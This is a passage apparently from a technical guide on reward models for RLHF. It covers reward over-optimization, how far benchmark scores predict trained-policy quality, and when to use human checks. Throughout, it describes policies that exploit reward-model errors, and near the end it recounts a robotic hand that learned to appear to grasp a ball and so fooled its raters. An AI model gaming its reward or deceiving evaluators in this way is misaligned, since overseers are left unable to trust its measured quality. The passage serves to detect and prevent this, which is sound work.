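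Random errors alone would not produce the fall in quality. Suppose each answer's reward is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance. This reward model ranks 75% of pairs correctly. When it picks the best of 16 answers, the chosen answer's reward is on average 2.5 standard deviations of quality above the mean, and its true quality is 1.25 above. Half of the gain in reward is therefore error, but sampling more answers still improves quality. Quality falls only when the errors are worse among the answers with the highest rewards, as with the invented sources. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

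Several of their findings matter to someone collecting labels:

- With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were little better than chance. Beyond that, more data raised true quality and reduced over-optimization.
- Training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times didn't help at all.
- A penalty for drifting from the starting model worked like stopping early. It did not raise the true quality reached at a given distance, although the researchers warn that this may depend on the training settings.
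- A larger policy gained less from training, but its quality peaked at about the same distance.

They also found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust when used to pick the best of 1,000 answers, regardless of model size or amount of training data. A test on fixed answers may therefore predict results quite well when the reward models share an architecture, a source of labels and a policy. The published reward models that developers choose between are rarely this similar.

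The gold model makes the experiment affordable, but it is also the main limitation. It has the same architecture as the models it was used to test and may make some of the same mistakes. It also can't reveal cases where human raters prefer the wrong answer.

Over-optimization also occurs in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also described how win rates, as judged by GPT-4, changed in DPO and similar methods. Correcting for length during training did not prevent win rates from declining.

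### How much more labels help

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) extended the experiment with newer, larger models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they sampled 8,192 answers and found the n at which best-of-n gave the highest true quality.

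The highest true quality closely followed a + b√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. On this curve, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons is reached by about 10,000. A curve based on log M fitted about equally well for the smallest reward model, so the exact formula is uncertain, but both curves flatten quickly. The pattern persisted when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

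Their theory helps explain the flattening. It treats the true quality of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Whatever the training method, the average gain in quality is then at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the allowed divergence from the starting policy and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If K is much smaller than the log term, the policy can't use everything the labels could teach it. If K is much larger, the extra freedom can't improve the bound and gives the policy more room to exploit errors. The divergence a developer allows should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons would justify adding at most about 2.3 to K.

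Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates ideal reinforcement learning. They did not use human labels or train any policies. A trained policy can learn to write answers that the starting model produces too rarely to appear in a sample of 8,192.

### Policies that people rated

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested benchmark scores against real votes. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, includes 16,038 preference pairs from Chatbot Arena, with votes by 6,120 people on answers from 20 models. It also has 2,555 prompts, mostly in subjects such as mathematics and coding, whose answers a program can check for correctness.

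Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models each scored all 128,000 answers. For each reward model, the researchers paired the answer with the highest reward for each prompt with another from the set, then trained Llama on the pairs with DPO. This produced nine policies that differed only in the reward model used to train them. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the policies without knowing which was which and cast 12,190 votes in six days.

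Accuracy on the human preference pairs was the best predictor of how much people liked the resulting policy, with a correlation of 0.77. How well a reward model ranked the 20 original models had almost no correlation with how much people liked the policy. DPO learns from individual pairs, so a reward model needs to do more than rank whole systems correctly.

Scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes, but that doesn't make a low score a good sign. Frick and colleagues deliberately chose reward models that did well on RewardBench, and small differences among models with similar scores may reflect little more than how closely each developer tuned its model to the benchmark.

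The 0.77 correlation is also uncertain, because with only nine reward models its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Choosing the best of many measures after seeing the results tends to inflate the figure. The benchmark also had an advantage because its preference pairs, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena. The correlation is likely to be weaker for a developer whose users want something different from Chatbot Arena's visitors.

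The policies differed little. The best scored 1216 on Chatbot Arena's scale and the worst 1172, so the best would win about 56% of votes against the worst. Untrained Llama scored 1178, higher than four of the nine policies, although the confidence intervals overlap. Training with a well-regarded reward model may therefore bring no improvement that people notice.

### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots, so a reward model is less likely to have seen them already. In most of the benchmark, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Questions in a separate set, such as naming a color of the rainbow, have several correct answers. On these, a reward model should score every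 correct answer above every wrong one without strongly favoring one correct answer over another. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the first RewardBench.

The researchers tested 113 reward models with best-of-16 on seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The benchmark's average score correlated at 0.87 with average performance on these tasks. The large number of reward models makes this the most precise result of its kind, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.82 to 0.91. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because many of the 113 were variants the researchers trained themselves.

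The result was different in reinforcement learning, where Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO, a common algorithm. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine sets of tasks before PPO. Poor reward models gave poorer policies, but reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised the average to about 60, and a higher score within that range made no clear difference.

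Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse because they came from a different line of models than the policy. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were both built on Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training, yet policies based on Tulu improved far less with reward models based on Llama Instruct. Results also dropped when the reward model was trained on different kinds of prompts than the policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own policy's starting model, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

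The reported result for each reward model is the best checkpoint from several training runs. This is a fair way to compare what each reward model can achieve, but it hides any decline after the peak. A developer who can't tell which checkpoint is best may end up with a worse policy than the one reported.

### Accuracy and the speed of learning

Accuracy measures how often a reward model ranks two answers correctly, but not how far apart it scores them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that this distance affects how fast a policy learns. If the policy's answers to a prompt all get nearly the same reward, the rewards provide little basis for favoring one over another, and the answers' true quality rises slowly even if the ranking is perfect.

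Suppose a policy gives a good answer half the time and a bad one otherwise. Reward model A always scores the good answer higher, but only by 0.02. Reward model B scores the two answers 1 apart but prefers the bad answer on 20% of prompts. A is more accurate, at 100% against 80%. But the initial push towards the preferred answer is proportional to the gap between the scores, so it is 50 times stronger with B. If the training penalty β is 0.05, the best policy under A gives the good answer only 60% of the time, because the gap is small relative to the penalty. The best policy under B gives it 80% of the time.

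In this example, the developer could multiply A's rewards by 50, and A would then be the better reward model for training. Rescaling is less useful when a reward model gives clearly different rewards to some kinds of answers and nearly equal rewards to others, because it also widens the gaps that were already large.

The spread of rewards also depends on the policy. A reward model may easily distinguish a strong model's answers from a weak model's, as many benchmarks require, but give very similar rewards to answers from the policy it is used to train. Razin and colleagues conclude that different policies need different reward models, so a benchmark that ignores the policy can't identify the best reward model for every policy. Developers can check the spread without human labels by sampling several answers to each prompt from the policy and measuring how much their rewards vary.

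### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. The researchers trained the same policy separately with each model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests while the one trained with RRM-32B got worse.

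On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written comments, the reasons behind RRM-32B's correct verdicts were wrong 59% of the time, against 40% for Qwen3-14B. In one example of this kind of mistake, a reward model compares two answers to someone whose presentation went badly. It picks the better answer, but for its bulleted list rather than its kindness. A policy trained on such verdicts may learn to write more lists.

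Lai and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter score, which counts a verdict only if the reasons also match a reference explanation. They correlated both scores with the average performance of the trained policies. The published correlations cover seven reward models, including RRM-32B. Recalculating them from the published scores without RRM-32B changes the comparison considerably:

| Benchmark | Verdict only, all seven | Verdict only, without RRM-32B | Verdict and reasons, all seven | Verdict and reasons, without RRM-32B |
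|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The stricter score is still the better predictor on all three benchmarks, but accuracy looks like a poor predictor mainly because of one reward model. Developers need to know about failures that accuracy doesn't predict, so that model shouldn't simply be dismissed as an outlier, though one failure can't show how common such failures are.

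The other six reward models were two Qwen models and two further-trained versions of each, one trained only on verdicts and the other on verdicts and reasons. The versions trained on reasons had the best stricter scores and produced the best policies. This is good evidence for training on reasons, but weaker evidence that the stricter score would predict results for unrelated reward models. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference explanations and checked the reasons against them. The researchers compared its checks with people's on only 53 examples, where the two mostly agreed.

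### Personal preferences

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can identify the answer that suits a particular user. Each of its 2,830 pairs contains two good answers, only one of which covers the points that mattered to the user who asked. The best model tested was about 76% accurate on its best subject.

The researchers then used six reward models for best-of-16 and for PPO training, and compared the benchmark's ranking of the reward models with their ranking by results. The rank correlations were 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Two older sets of personalized preferences had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. But with six reward models, a random order would reach 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time, so the study can't show that any of these benchmarks predicts the results. Ma and colleagues call the rankings statistically robust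 because each accuracy comes from hundreds of pairs. That makes each accuracy more precise, but the correlations are still calculated from only six reward models.

The smallest InternLM2 reward model had the lowest accuracy, not far above chance, but came second in both comparisons. The largest InternLM2 model was more accurate but came last in both. All six reward models improved on the untrained policy with best-of-16, but two made it worse on average with PPO. The researchers set the penalty for drifting from the starting model to zero, so over-optimization is a likely cause, though unstable training could have the same effect.

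The policy had only 0.5 billion parameters, and an AI judge scored its answers. The judge had agreed with people on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs, but one answer in each pair was written to miss what the user wanted. Telling the two answers apart is easier than grading answers from a small model trained with PPO.

### Why the correlations differ

| Study | Reward models | Use of the reward model | Measure of the result | Correlation with accuracy |
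|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Task scores | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Task scores | Flat among decent reward models |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Human votes | 0.77 |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | PPO | Task scores | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Best-of-16 and PPO | AI judge | 0.26 and 0.37 (ranks) |

These figures conflict less than they seem to, because only the result for 113 reward models is precise. With seven reward models, a correlation of 0.37 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.5 to 0.88, which includes both of the high correlations in the table.

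A narrow range of quality among the reward models also lowers the correlation, as it does with judges, even if the benchmark is equally good. The 113 reward models ran from poor to excellent, a difference that almost any reasonable test can detect. The seven that Lai and colleagues compared were all between 72.9% and 76.3% accurate on HelpSteer3.

The training method probably also accounts for part of the difference. Best-of-16 closely resembles a benchmark, since the reward model picks from a few answers that the policy already tends to write. Frick and colleagues' DPO training also used a fixed set of the starting model's answers. PPO moves the policy away from those answers and can lead it to ones that exploit the reward model's weaknesses. The flat result for 17 reward models and the failure of RRM-32B both occurred with PPO.

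Finally, the studies measured success in different ways. A reward model that helps a policy solve more mathematics problems may not make it more pleasant to talk to, and a benchmark can predict one improvement without the other.

For best-of-n with a small n, a developer can therefore reasonably choose a reward model by its score on a benchmark that resembles the task. For reinforcement learning, a benchmark is better for ruling out poor reward models than for choosing the best one. The developer should then train a small policy with each of the two or three highest-scoring candidates and have people compare the results.

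### Why the training judge should not be the final evaluator

When an AI judge or reward model supplies the reward, the policy learns to produce outputs that score well, including ones that the judge overrates by mistake. If the same judge then evaluates the policy, it counts those overrated outputs as improvements. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the training reward kept rising while true quality fell.

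Correcting the judge's results with old human labels doesn't solve this, because training changes the judge's error rates. The policy learns to avoid the mistakes the judge catches, so the judge accepts most of its remaining bad answers. Prediction-powered inference still works if people label a fresh random sample of the new policy's answers.

Using a different judge for the final evaluation helps, although the two may share weaknesses. The developer also shouldn't use the second judge to choose checkpoints.

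### Human checks before, during and after training

Human scores are most useful when they cover answers from the policy that the developer is actually training. A developer can collect them at four points:

1. **Before training, test best-of-n.** Take 200 prompts and sample 64 answers to each from the starting policy. Have raters compare a random answer with the one that the reward model picks from 4, from 16 and from all 64. If people's preference for the picked answer levels off or falls as the number grows, the reward model is already overrating some answers. Gao and colleagues found a similar relationship between reward and true quality in best-of-n and reinforcement learning, so this is a cheap early warning. Passing it doesn't guarantee safety, because reinforcement learning can move much further from the starting policy.

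2. **During training, compare checkpoints with the starting policy.** Save a checkpoint each time the reward or the divergence has risen by a set amount, and have raters compare its answers to new prompts with the starting policy's without knowing which is which. With 200 comparisons, a win rate has a margin of about 7 points, so a fall from 65% to 55% between two checkpoints is only just detectable. Raters should also read some of the answers with the highest rewards, where overrated answers collect. These should stay out of the win rate, which needs a random sample.

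3. **Retrain the reward model on the new answers.** If raters find that the policy is exploiting a weakness, their comparisons show the reward model what it got wrong. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the final quality, where β is the constant from their formula for reinforcement learning. Going from one round to two would add 0.69βd, and going from two to four would add the same again. They did not test this estimate, which assumes that every round behaves alike. It also leaves the loss from ordinary random errors unchanged.

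4. **Keep a separate human evaluation for the end.** It needs prompts that played no part in training or in choosing checkpoints, and preferably raters who supplied no training labels. If the developer keeps adjusting the policy in response to the results, this set becomes another training signal and has to be replaced.

Human raters can be fooled too. In an early experiment by Christiano and colleagues, a robotic hand learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. The final raters therefore need enough time and the right tools to check whether an answer is correct, especially if the training raters judged mostly by appearance.
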